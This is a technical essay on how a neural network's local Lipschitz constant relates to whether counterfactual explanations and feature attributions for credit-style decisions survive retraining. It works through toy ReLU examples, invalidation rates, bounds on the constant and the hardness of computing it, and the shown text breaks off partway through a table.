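# Local Lipschitz continuity and the consistency of explanations across related models

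## Counterfactuals, attributions and retrained models

Lenders and hospitals use neural networks to help make decisions about people, who often want to know the reasons for those decisions. One common answer is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells her it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Suppose she changes jobs, reaches £45,000 and applies again a year later. By then the lender has replaced the model that the explanation described with one retrained on newer data, and the new model rejects her at £45,000 too.

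Another common explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. Retraining can change attributions too. The old model may have refused an applicant mainly for her low income, while the new one refuses the same applicant mainly for her short employment. An explanation is consistent if it holds across related models like these, meaning that the counterfactual keeps its class or the attributions stay similar. Some researchers argue that consistency depends largely on the network's local Lipschitz constant, roughly the maximum rate at which its output can change near an input.

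### Networks and their gradients

The lender's model is a binary classifier that takes a list of features $x$ and assigns one of two classes, "approve" or "refuse". A neural network does this by computing a single number, the logit $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ denotes the trained weights. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of zero gives a probability of one half, so a lender whose approval threshold is one half approves whenever the logit is positive. The points where the logit equals zero form the decision boundary.

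The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives, for each feature, how fast the logit rises as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. ReLU neurons pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, so for a fixed set of active neurons, a ReLU network computes a weighted sum. The input space therefore splits into flat-sided regions, one for each pattern of active neurons, and within each region the network is exactly linear: $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. The gradient there is the constant vector $w$, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary if the boundary crosses the region. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this structure.

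A toy network with two hidden neurons shows the pattern. Its inputs are income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, both on a standardised scale:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2) - 0.5$$

Where only the first neuron is active, the logit equals $x_1+x_2-1.5$ and the gradient is $(1,1)$, so income and savings count equally. Where both are active, the logit equals $x_2+0.5$ and the gradient is $(0,1)$, so earning more than 2 no longer raises the logit. The decision boundary follows $x_1+x_2=1.5$ until income reaches 2, then follows $x_2=-0.5$.

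### Counterfactuals

Finding a counterfactual is a constrained minimisation. Write $F(x)$ for the class that the model assigns and $c$ for the class the person wants. The counterfactual is

$$x_c = \arg\min_{x'\,:\,F(x')=c} q(x',x)$$

where $q$ is whatever the designer wants to keep small. The distance $\|x-x_c\|$ is the cost. In a minimum-cost counterfactual $q$ is simply this distance, usually the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$) or the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$). For large networks an exact solution is rarely practical. Wachter and colleagues instead keep the weights fixed and search for an $x'$ that minimises $\lambda(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$, where $y'$ is the target output and $d$ the distance. They raise $\lambda$ until the output comes close enough to the target.

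In the toy network, an applicant at $(0.6, 0.6)$ has a logit of −0.3. The nearest approved points lie just beyond $(0.75, 0.75)$, at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.21. If retraining changes only the constant at the end of the formula, from −0.5 to −0.6, the boundary moves out to $x_1+x_2=1.6$ and a point just beyond $(0.75, 0.75)$ is no longer approved. A search for the closest counterfactual always stops just past the boundary, so small shifts like this can invalidate its result.

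The closest point on the approved side may also be one that no real applicant could occupy. Wachter and colleagues noted that their search is essentially the one researchers use to produce adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people barely notice but a classifier's output changes. Such images seem to fall slightly outside the space of real images. Data-supported counterfactuals exclude unrealistic points like these. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) defines them by adding to the minimisation the condition that $x'$ has positive probability density under the data distribution, and calls the minimum-cost kind "sparse". The true distribution is unknown, so in practice a second model approximates it, often a variational autoencoder trained to compress and regenerate the data. The extra condition cannot lower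 the minimum cost, because the search runs over fewer candidates.

### Attributions

The simplest attribution is saliency, which uses the components of the input gradient as feature scores. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to $x$, and multiplies each component by the difference between that feature's value in $x$ and its baseline value. Shapley-type attributions, of which SHAP is the best known, use a rule from game theory. They switch features from baseline to actual values one at a time and average each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders.

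These methods measure different things, and they can disagree about a single model. At the point $(3,1)$ in the toy network, saliency gives income a score of 0 and savings a score of 1, since more income would not change the logit there. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give 1.25 and 0.75, and Shapley values give 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, which is the logit at $(3,1)$ minus the logit at the baseline. Any comparison between models therefore has to use the same attribution method throughout, or it will confuse differences between methods with differences between models.

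### Why models change, and why equally good ones differ

Lenders routinely retrain credit models. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives a recession as one reason. Another is that borrowers may change their behaviour in large numbers in response to the explanations they receive, which shifts the data the next model learns from. The paper also reports that Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal remedy, in which the lender treats the counterfactual as a promise and grants the loan to anyone who makes the recommended changes, whatever the current model predicts.

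It is not obvious that an explanation should survive every update. If a recession has made loans at an income of £45,000 riskier, the second refusal reflects a real change in risk. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) makes this point and aims only for robustness to trivial changes, such as retraining on new data from the same distribution. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* that no counterfactual could survive arbitrarily large changes. The case for consistency is strongest where the change carries almost no information about the world. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues study two such changes, a new random seed (the arbitrary number that fixes the network's initial weights) and the removal of one training example.

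One might expect such changes to be harmless, since accuracy hardly moves. But accuracy constrains individual decisions only loosely. Two binary classifiers that are each right on 80% of inputs can disagree on as many as 40% of them, if they make their mistakes in different places. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention in 2001 to the many models that fit the same data about equally well and named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Researchers now also speak of model multiplicity. The Rashomon set contains every model $h$ in some class whose loss $L(h)$ comes within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best achievable:

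$$\mathcal{R} = \{h : L(h) \le L(h_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon\}$$

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, traces the effect to lost information. The recorded features capture only part of what determines an outcome, and the training set is a finite sample even of that. The missing information allows several interpretations of the data, and the developer's choices select one. Some of those choices are deliberate, some follow convention, and others, like the random seed, are arbitrary. The review also reports that studies have repeatedly found conflicting attributions within a Rashomon set, and counterfactuals from one model in the set that fail on others.

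How much similarly accurate models disagree has to be measured, because the theoretical worst case can overstate it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined scoring models for about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. Models with different coefficients and similar accuracy agreed on individuals far more often than the theoretical minimum. Those models were sparse linear scores with whole-number coefficients, though, and deep networks have much more freedom to differ. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested small neural networks on four tabular datasets and found that changing only the random seed altered about 4.6% of test predictions.

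An average of that kind probably understates the risk to a counterfactual, because it covers all test inputs, easy and hard. In the medical models of *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), cases with higher expected accuracy also received more consistent predictions. A minimum-cost counterfactual is a borderline case by construction, with a predicted probability barely past one half.

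### Measuring consistency

For counterfactuals the standard measure is the invalidation rate. Let $\Theta$ be a distribution over the weights of changed models, for example the weights that result from training with different seeds. The invalidation rate of a counterfactual $x_c$ is the probability that a model drawn from $\Theta$ disagrees with the base model about it:

$$IV(x_c,\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\Theta}\,\mathbb{1}\big[F(x_c;\theta') \ne F(x_c;\theta)\big]$$

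The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the classes differ and 0 otherwise, so the rate can be estimated by counting. If the lender trains 100 models with new seeds and 12 of them refuse the applicant at £45,000, the estimate is 12/100 = 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.03. The applicant will meet only one of these models, so her estimated chance of a second refusal is 0.12 if the lender changes only the seed. The same counterfactual can have a very different rate with another $\Theta$. Kostrzewa and Zięba report the complement, here 0.88, as robustness, and other authors call it validity after retraining. Some papers instead use "invalidation rate" for the chance that advice fails because the person carried it out imprecisely.

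Attributions have no class to keep or lose, so their consistency is a matter of degree. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, compare two models' attributions for the same input in several ways, of which two matter most for tabular data. Spearman's rank correlation orders the $n$ features by score in each model and compares the orders. If $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and no scores tie, then

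$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that both models have in common. Two lists of five that share three features overlap by 0.6.

The two measures can give very different results. If the top five of 20 features trade places with the next five, each moving by exactly five ranks, Spearman's correlation is still 0.81, but the top-5 overlap is zero. For anyone who reads only the top of the list, the explanation has changed completely. This matters in practice under US credit law. As Barocas and colleagues describe, a creditor who refuses an application must send the applicant its specific reasons, in practice no more than four. If a lender took those reasons from the top attributions, its letter after such a retraining would share no reasons with the old one.

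Overlap also needs a baseline. Two random lists of five drawn from 20 features overlap by 0.25 on average, and by more than 0.6 if there are only eight features. Black, Leino and Fredrikson therefore compare the agreement between models with the agreement between attributions for different inputs to the same model. If agreement between models is hardly higher, retraining has changed the explanation about as much as switching to a different applicant would.

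### Changing the model and changing the input

Consistency compares explanations of the same input across models with different weights. Much of the literature uses "robustness" or "stability" for a different property, in which the model stays fixed and the input changes slightly. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these meanings. For a single model, a counterfactual method is robust to input changes if it gives similar applicants similar advice, and a counterfactual is robust to noisy execution if it still works for someone whose income ends up slightly off the recommended figure.

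A model's saliency scores can be fully robust to input changes and still disagree with those of an equally accurate model. Suppose income and savings are so closely correlated in the training data that either one predicts repayment equally well. One linear model may then put all its weight on income, and an equally accurate one may put all of it on savings. Each model has the same gradient at every input, so its saliency scores don't change when the input does. Yet the two models have no important feature in common. For counterfactuals, too, Jiang and colleagues cite work on linear models which found that robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are, in general, independent.

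The local Lipschitz constant measures how much a model's output can change as the input changes while the weights stay fixed, but retraining changes the weights. Using local smoothness to predict whether an explanation will still hold after retraining therefore requires an argument that links the two kinds of change. The prediction must also rely on the current model alone, because the lender advises the applicant before the next model exists.

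## What the local Lipschitz constant measures

Take an input $x$ and a neighbourhood $S$ around it, such as all points within distance $r$. The local Lipschitz constant of the logit $f$ on $S$ is the steepest slope between any two points of $S$:

$$K(S)=\sup_{u,v\in S,\;u\ne v}\frac{|f(u)-f(v)|}{\|u-v\|}$$

If $K(S)=3$, moving an applicant's features by 0.2 within $S$ changes her logit by at most 0.6. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the constant this way, over all pairs of points in $S$. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, fix one of the two points at the centre of $S$, which can give a smaller constant.

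*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) warns against confusing the local Lipschitz constant with local Lipschitz continuity. A function is locally Lipschitz continuous if some finite Lipschitz constant exists near every point. Every ReLU network has this property, but the size of the constant $K$ varies from place to place.

### The constant as the largest gradient

For a differentiable function on a convex $S$, $K$ equals the largest gradient norm in $S$. Convexity means that the straight segment between any two points of $S$ stays inside it, so one can add up the changes along the segment:

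$$f(v)-f(u)=\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(u+t(v-u)\big)^\top (v-u)\,dt \;\le\; \max_{z\in S}\|\nabla f(z)\|\,\|v-u\|$$

Hence $K$ is no larger than the largest gradient norm. It is also no smaller, because a tiny step along the gradient from the steepest point achieves that slope. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) reach the same equality through the mean value theorem in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The equality can fail when $S$ is shaped like a horseshoe. If a logit climbs gently along the horseshoe, its values at the two tips differ a lot even though the tips are close together across the gap, so $K$ can exceed the largest gradient norm.

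$K$ also depends on the choice of distance. Measuring steps by the sum of absolute changes ($\ell_1$) instead of the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) makes $K$ the largest gradient component in absolute value. A gradient of $(1,1)$ gives $K = 1$ under $\ell_1$ and $K = \sqrt2$ under $\ell_2$. Distances from here on are $\ell_2$ unless stated otherwise.

A ReLU network has no gradient on the borders between its linear regions. Jordan and Dimakis extended the equality to such functions with a generalised gradient, which at a border includes the gradients on both sides and every vector between them. The vectors in between are never longer than the longest of those gradients, so including the borders doesn't raise the maximum. $K$ is therefore the largest gradient norm among the linear regions that overlap $S$.

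The toy network from before, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2)-0.5$, has four regions:

| Active neurons | Region | Gradient | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $x_1+x_2<1,\ x_1<2$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| First only | $x_1+x_2>1,\ x_1<2$ | $(1,1)$ | 1.41 |
| Both | $x_1+x_2>1,\ x_1>2$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| Second only | $x_1+x_2<1,\ x_1>2$ | $(-1,0)$ | 1 |

On a ball of radius 0.5 around $(0,0)$, $K$ is 0, so an applicant there can improve her income and savings slightly without changing her logit. On a ball of radius 0.9 around $(3,1)$, $K$ is 1. If the radius grows to 1.1, the ball crosses the line $x_1=2$ into a steeper region and $K$ rises to 1.41. Enlarging a neighbourhood can never lower $K$. The global constant, which takes $S$ to be the whole input space, is also 1.41.

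In deep networks, local figures can be far smaller than global ones. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, studied a randomly generated network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each. The simplest global bound was about $3\times10^{10}$, while the gradient norm at the point they examined was 0.0015. As they shrank the ball around that point, their guaranteed local bound fell by many orders of magnitude, to nearly 0.0015. Some of the gap comes from looseness in the global bound, and it may differ in trained networks, since this one had random weights. On a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits, replacing the global bound with local ones increased the average distance they could guarantee by a factor of 6.14.

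### How far away the boundary must be

Suppose the desired class is the one with positive logits, and a counterfactual $x$ has margin $m=f(x)>0$. Within a ball of radius $r$ on which the constant is $K$, every point $x'$ satisfies

$$f(x')\ \ge\ m-K\|x'-x\|$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|x'-x\|<m/K$. Since the bound holds only within the ball of radius $r$, the decision boundary is guaranteed to be at least $\min(m/K, r)$ away from $x$.

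Two counterfactuals with $m=1$ have the same logit and the same confidence, but their guaranteed distances from the boundary depend on $K$. With $K=10$, the boundary is at least 0.1 away. With $K=0.5$, it is at least 2 away, provided that $K=0.5$ holds on a ball of radius 2 or more. If the features are standardised and one standard deviation of income is £15,000, a change in income alone must be at least £1,500 to reach the boundary in the first case and at least £30,000 in the second.

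At the point $(3,1)$ in the toy network, the guarantee depends on the radius of the ball. The logit there is 1.5. On the ball of radius 0.9, $K=1$ and $m/K=1.5$, which exceeds the radius, so the guarantee is 0.9. On the ball of radius 1.1, $K=1.41$ and $m/K=1.06$, which is within the radius, so the guarantee is 1.06. The nearest boundary point is $(3,-0.5)$, at a distance of 1.5. The steep region that raises $K$ on the larger ball lies at lower incomes, and the shortest path to the boundary doesn't enter it.

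The bound is conservative. If $K$ is small relative to the margin, the boundary must be far away, but a large $K$ does not mean the boundary is close, since the steep slope may lead away from it or lie in another part of the ball. The ratio $m/K$ gives the exact distance only where the network is linear all the way to the boundary and the shortest route runs along the gradient. With more than two classes, Xu and Sivaranjani take $m$ as the lead of the top logit over the runner-up and divide it by $\sqrt2K$, where $K$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector. Applying either form to a retrained model also requires a limit on how far retraining moves the logits.

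### Shrinking the logit

If an engineer multiplies the logit by 0.01, every slope shrinks by a factor of 100, and so does $K$, which makes the network a hundred times smoother by that measure alone. The margin $m$ shrinks by the same factor, so $m/K$ does not change. Decisions stay the same because the logit keeps its sign, and attribution rankings stay the same because saliency, integrated gradients and Shapley values all scale with the function. The only visible difference is in the probabilities. A logit of 4, which means 98% confidence, becomes 0.04, which means 51%.

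$K$ is therefore meaningful only relative to the margin, and comparing two networks without it can mislead. Jordan and Dimakis tracked the exact constant of small networks during training on synthetic data and found that it rose. Part of that rise may only reflect the scale of the logits, since scaling up the logits of correctly classified points lowers the usual training loss.

In a more informative comparison, Xu and Sivaranjani trained two digit classifiers with the same architecture, one with a gradient penalty, and both reached at least 98% accuracy. The penalised network had lower $K$ estimates at every radius, but smaller logits could have caused this. It also made fewer errors when an optimiser searched for small input changes that would flip the class. Smaller logits do not explain that result, because rescaling the logits does not move the decision boundaries.

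### Logits and probabilities

Some authors measure $K$ on the probability $p=\sigma(f(x))$ instead of the logit. The chain rule connects the two slopes:

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the decision boundary, 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. Its maximum, 0.25, is the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid. Luo and colleagues prove this after having found a value of 1 in earlier work. High confidence alone therefore lowers $K$ in probability space.

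For example, if a linear model's logit has gradient norm 2, the logit is equally smooth everywhere, but the slope of the probability is 0.5 at the decision boundary and about 0.02 at a point with 99% confidence. Someone who looked only at the probability would conclude that the confident point lies in a region 25 times as smooth.

Black and colleagues look for counterfactuals with high confidence and a low $K$, and their search objective defines $K$ on the sigmoid output. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) also defines $K$ on a probability. A low $K$ defined this way partly counts high confidence a second time. If confident, low-$K$ counterfactuals survive retraining, that alone does not show whether smoothness contributed. An experimenter could separate smoothness from confidence by measuring $K$ on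 the logit, or by comparing counterfactuals with equal confidence.

The coupling weakens when the neighbourhood is large, because $K$ is a maximum over $S$. If $S$ reaches the decision boundary, it includes points where the factor is 0.25, however confident the model is at the centre, and the distance bound becomes looser. In the linear model, the point with 99% confidence has a logit of about 4.6 and lies 2.3 from the boundary. The logit version of $m/K$ gives exactly this distance. On a ball that reaches the boundary, the probability version gives $(0.99-0.5)/0.5=0.98$, less than half the true distance.

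### Slope and curvature

A small $K$ limits how steep a function is. It does not limit how abruptly the steepness changes. Consider

$$f(x)=0.001\,\sin(100x)$$

The function $0.001\sin(100x)$ has slope $0.1\cos(100x)$, so $K=0.1$, but the slope changes from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$ over a distance of about 0.03. The Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which measures curvature, is 10, a hundred times $K$. If the wavelength and amplitude shrink in proportion, $K$ stays at 0.1 while the curvature grows without limit. In contrast, a linear function with slope 10 has $K=10$ and no curvature. Black and colleagues remark that linearity does not imply Lipschitzness. They evidently mean Lipschitzness with a small constant, since every linear function has a finite one.

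$K$ limits how much gradients can differ. Each gradient has a norm of at most $K$, so two of them differ by at most $2K$. In the sine example this limit is 0.2, which is large enough to allow a complete reversal from 0.1 to −0.1. A saliency score would then change from "raises the logit" to "lowers the logit" while the output hardly changed.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the natural measure of curvature for twice-differentiable functions. Wang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, moving a distance of at most $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most $\delta$ times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. They also state a theorem bounding the rate of change of saliency scores by a quantity of order $K$. The sine function is a counterexample to such a bound for functions in general, so the theorem must require more than a small $K$.

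In ReLU networks the gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions. In the toy network, for instance, it jumps from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$ at $x_1=2$. Points on opposite sides of that line can be arbitrarily close, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant on any neighbourhood that straddles it, although $K$ there is only 1.41. Curvature in this sense matters chiefly for attributions, because they depend on gradients, whereas the logit determines whether a counterfactual keeps its class.

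### Estimating the constant

$K$ is at least as large as the slope between any two points in $S$ and the gradient norm at any point in $S$. Sampling many points and keeping the largest value therefore gives a lower bound on $K$. This takes little compute and works for networks of any size. A method called CLEVER fits an extreme-value distribution to the sampled maxima to extrapolate to the true maximum, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on $K$.

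Upper bounds need an argument that covers every point of $S$. The simplest one takes the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors together. For the toy network this gives $1.62\times1.41=2.29$, which is 62% above the true global constant. The product is loose because consecutive layers need not stretch the same direction the most.

Interval methods compute a range for each neuron's input as $x$ varies over the neighbourhood $S$. A ReLU whose range is entirely positive has slope 1, one whose range is entirely negative has slope 0, and the slopes of the rest remain uncertain. On the ball of radius 0.9 around $(3,1)$, both toy neurons have positive ranges, so the method finds the gradient $(0,1)$ and the exact local Lipschitz constant.

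Semidefinite methods use the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. They express this for all neurons as a single matrix inequality and search for the smallest $K$ it can certify. LipSDP is the best-known example.

Jordan and Dimakis measured the errors of several such methods against exact values from their own algorithm, LipMIP. The networks they used had three small hidden layers. Some were trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with a small box around an image as the neighbourhood. Others were trained on synthetic data, with a unit cube as the neighbourhood.

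| Method | Result | Error, digits | Error, synthetic | Seconds, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.3 |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% | 21 |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| LipLP (LipMIP with relaxed constraints) | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.2 |
| FastLip (interval method) | Upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% | 21 |
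| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 |

The comparison puts LipSDP at a disadvantage, because it computes only a global $\ell_2$ constant and the test concerned a local constant in another norm. The direction of the error matters more than its size. An upper bound on $K$ makes the "guaranteed" distance $m/K$ too short, which is safe, but a lower bound makes it too long, by 72% if $K$ is underestimated by 42%. The errors also grew during training, so estimates for two networks at different stages may not be comparable.

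### Why exact values are out of reach for large networks

The 2018 paper *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* contains the first proof that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. No known algorithm solves such problems in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Jordan and Dimakis then showed that approximating the constant is also hard. If the exponential time hypothesis holds (a standard conjecture that a certain logic problem takes exponential time), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ constant even to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network.

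Having few inputs, such as the dozen a credit model may have, makes the problem only somewhat easier, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The obvious algorithm visits every linear region and takes the largest gradient. For $\ell$ layers with at most $n$ neurons each and $d$ inputs, the number of regions can grow like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. A single hidden layer of 100 neurons can cut a ten-feature input space into about 19 trillion regions. They prove, under the same hypothesis, that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case.

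Depth alone makes a network's Lipschitz constant hard to compute. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) constructs a deep network with a single input, whose slope on each interval is proportional to the number of clauses that one assignment satisfies in a logic formula. Finding the steepest interval therefore also finds the assignment that satisfies the most clauses. Even approximating the constant within a factor of 22/21, about 5%, is NP-hard.

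These are worst cases, and exact methods work on small networks. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for the digit networks, which had 60 hidden neurons. Splittgerber's method applies to any piecewise linear network. It splits $S$ into smaller pieces, computes an upper bound on the gradient norm in each, and discards every piece whose bound is below a gradient norm already found elsewhere. Stopping it early still gives valid lower and upper bounds.

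Upper bounds can now be computed for much larger networks. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), Ebihara, Dai and colleagues described their semidefinite programs as intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, and replaced the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the input. LipSDP has a related difficulty because its matrix inequality grows with the network's depth. The ECLipsE algorithms break this inequality into one small problem per layer, and the main version's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026).

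Xu and Sivaranjani added local information to this family. Their algorithm bounds how far each neuron's input can move within the ball, uses that bound to narrow the neuron's possible slopes, and passes the result to the next layer. They tested it on networks with random weights, five inputs, up to 70 layers and up to 120 neurons per layer, with a limit of one hour per run. Their trained digit classifiers had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons, a size that would suit many models of tabular data.

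The difficulty of computing a local Lipschitz constant depends as much on the radius of the ball as on the network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that local constants can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is sufficiently small. In the easiest case, the ball lies inside one linear region and a single gradient determines the constant. On large balls, methods that propagate ranges through the layers become uninformative. But a user of the distance bound cannot simply choose a tiny ball, because the guarantee holds only inside it. Hamman and colleagues note that the local constant is often unavailable and use sampled differences in the model's output instead.

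## Why a more distant counterfactual is not always more consistent

In a linear model, asking the applicant to go further past the decision boundary usually protects her against small shifts in that boundary. A counterfactual's distance from the original input is also much easier to compute than a local Lipschitz constant, so if distance predicted consistency in general, nobody would need to measure smoothness.

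### The case for paying more

Let the model be $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, and take a refused applicant at distance $q$ from the boundary. Her shortest way across runs along $w$. A counterfactual that continues for a distance $l$ past the boundary costs $q+l$ and has a margin of $\|w\|\,l$, so each unit of extra cost takes her one unit further from the boundary. Suppose retraining replaces $w$ with $w'$. Moving the counterfactual a further distance $s$ along $w$ then changes the new model's logit by

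$$s\,\frac{w'^\top w}{\|w\|}$$

If the old and new weight vectors are less than 90° apart and the new model approves a counterfactual, it also approves every more distant one in the same direction, so extra distance cannot raise the invalidation rate. For example, suppose retraining shifts the boundary by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A counterfactual 0.01 past the old boundary fails on 46% of the new models, one 0.1 past it on 16%, and one 0.2 past it on 2%.

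The condition on the angle can fail. In the earlier pair of equally accurate models, one uses only income and the other only savings. Their weight vectors are perpendicular, so no rise in income will change the savings model's prediction.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, stated the trade-off as a theorem that, of two counterfactuals for the same person, the one with the lower cost is at least as likely to fail, in expectation. Their proof splits each cost into the distance to the boundary and the distance past it. It assumes that the boundary's random movement averages zero, that the distance to the boundary has the same distribution for both counterfactuals, and that the chance of survival rises with the distance past the boundary. The result follows mostly from the assumption about survival. The equal-distribution assumption excludes counterfactuals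 whose extra cost comes from moving parallel to the boundary, which doesn't improve their chance of survival even in a linear model.

They also derived an invalidation rate for a linear model whose boundary moves a distance $\delta$ into the approved side without rotating. They assumed that the search for a counterfactual has the same chance of stopping at every step, so the distances past the boundary follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\rho$. The invalidation rate is then $1-e^{-\rho\delta}$, the share of counterfactuals that the boundary moves past. With $\delta=0.05$, the rate is 39% if the mean distance is 0.1 and 22% if it is 0.2.

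The changes that a real update makes to a model need not average zero. Rawal and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, on bail records from 1978 and retrained it on records from 1980. The old model was still 94% accurate on the newer records, yet the update invalidated 98% of its minimum-cost counterfactuals. Many of them might have stayed valid at a greater distance, but the theorem does not specify how much greater.

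### Counterfactuals on the data manifold

Pawelczyk and colleagues also questioned minimum-cost advice, but they proposed data-supported counterfactuals instead. They proved that, given a perfect generative model of the data, such a counterfactual costs at most twice the minimum. The proof assumes that the classifier also approves the realistic point nearest to the minimum-cost counterfactual. If every realistic approved applicant is far from the decision boundary, that assumption fails and the cost can be much higher.

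They also give an upper bound on the average cost needed for a counterfactual that both models approve. The bound grows with the models' errors on refused applicants and with the average difference between the models' scores. It does not imply that a costlier counterfactual is more likely to satisfy both models.

The evidence for consistency comes from experiments on two credit datasets with linear models and random forests. Counterfactuals were generated from one model and tested on others whose error rates were within 0.05 of the first model's. A method that searched with a variational autoencoder beat two minimum-cost methods on almost every model. Its counterfactuals also required larger changes, measured in percentiles of each feature.

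Two methods gave one applicant in the data different advice. She had three payments that were 30–59 days late, none 60–89 days late and four more than 90 days late. An integer-programming method recommended reducing the first count from three to two and raising the 60–89 day count from zero to two. The autoencoder method recommended no late payments of any kind and an income of 2,754 instead of 2,700. The first recommendation exploits a quirk of one model. Hardly anyone in the training data became creditworthy by paying later, so a different model is unlikely to share that quirk. The second recommendation is more likely to hold across both models because both were trained on many applicants with clean records who repaid.

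This is a good argument for staying near the data, but the experiment does not separate the effect of data support from that of distance, since the data-supported counterfactuals were also more distant. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) distinguishes the nearest realistic point across the boundary from a "conservative" counterfactual, which is realistic and also lies well inside the approved region. It adds that some points off the manifold may be robust too. Even real data points can lack robustness. In tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba, nearest-neighbour counterfactuals were about as distant as those from robust methods but 12 to 18 percentage points less robust on three of four datasets.

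Rawal and colleagues found that data-supported counterfactuals were not uniformly safer and had a 100% failure rate in some tests. This seems to contradict Pawelczyk and colleagues, but the data-supported method in those tests was the same integer-programming method that Pawelczyk and colleagues classed as minimum-cost. It restricts each feature to values that occur in the data, which still allows combinations that nobody has, like the late payments above. One of the 100% failure rates, on German credit data, is also based on a single counterfactual. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that model the whole data distribution.

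### When there is another boundary

Deep networks add a difficulty that linear models do not have. Going further from one part of the decision boundary can bring a counterfactual closer to another part. Doubling one weight in the toy network is enough to produce this:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2)-0.5$$

Up to an income of 2, the boundary still follows $x_1+x_2=1.5$. Beyond that, extra income now lowers the logit, perhaps because the few past applicants with high incomes and low savings defaulted. The boundary therefore turns a right angle at $(2,-0.5)$ and rises along $x_2=x_1-2.5$. With income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis, the boundary is a V with left arm $H_1$ and right arm $H_2$, and the model approves applicants above it.

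The applicant at $(0.6,0.6)$ lies to the left of $H_1$, and the model refuses her. If she raises only her income, she crosses $H_1$ into the V at 0.9 and leaves it across $H_2$ at 3.1, where the model refuses her again. The table compares three points on this path with a counterfactual that raises only her savings.

| Income, savings | Cost | Distance to $H_1$ | Distance to $H_2$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
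| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.48 | 0.1 |
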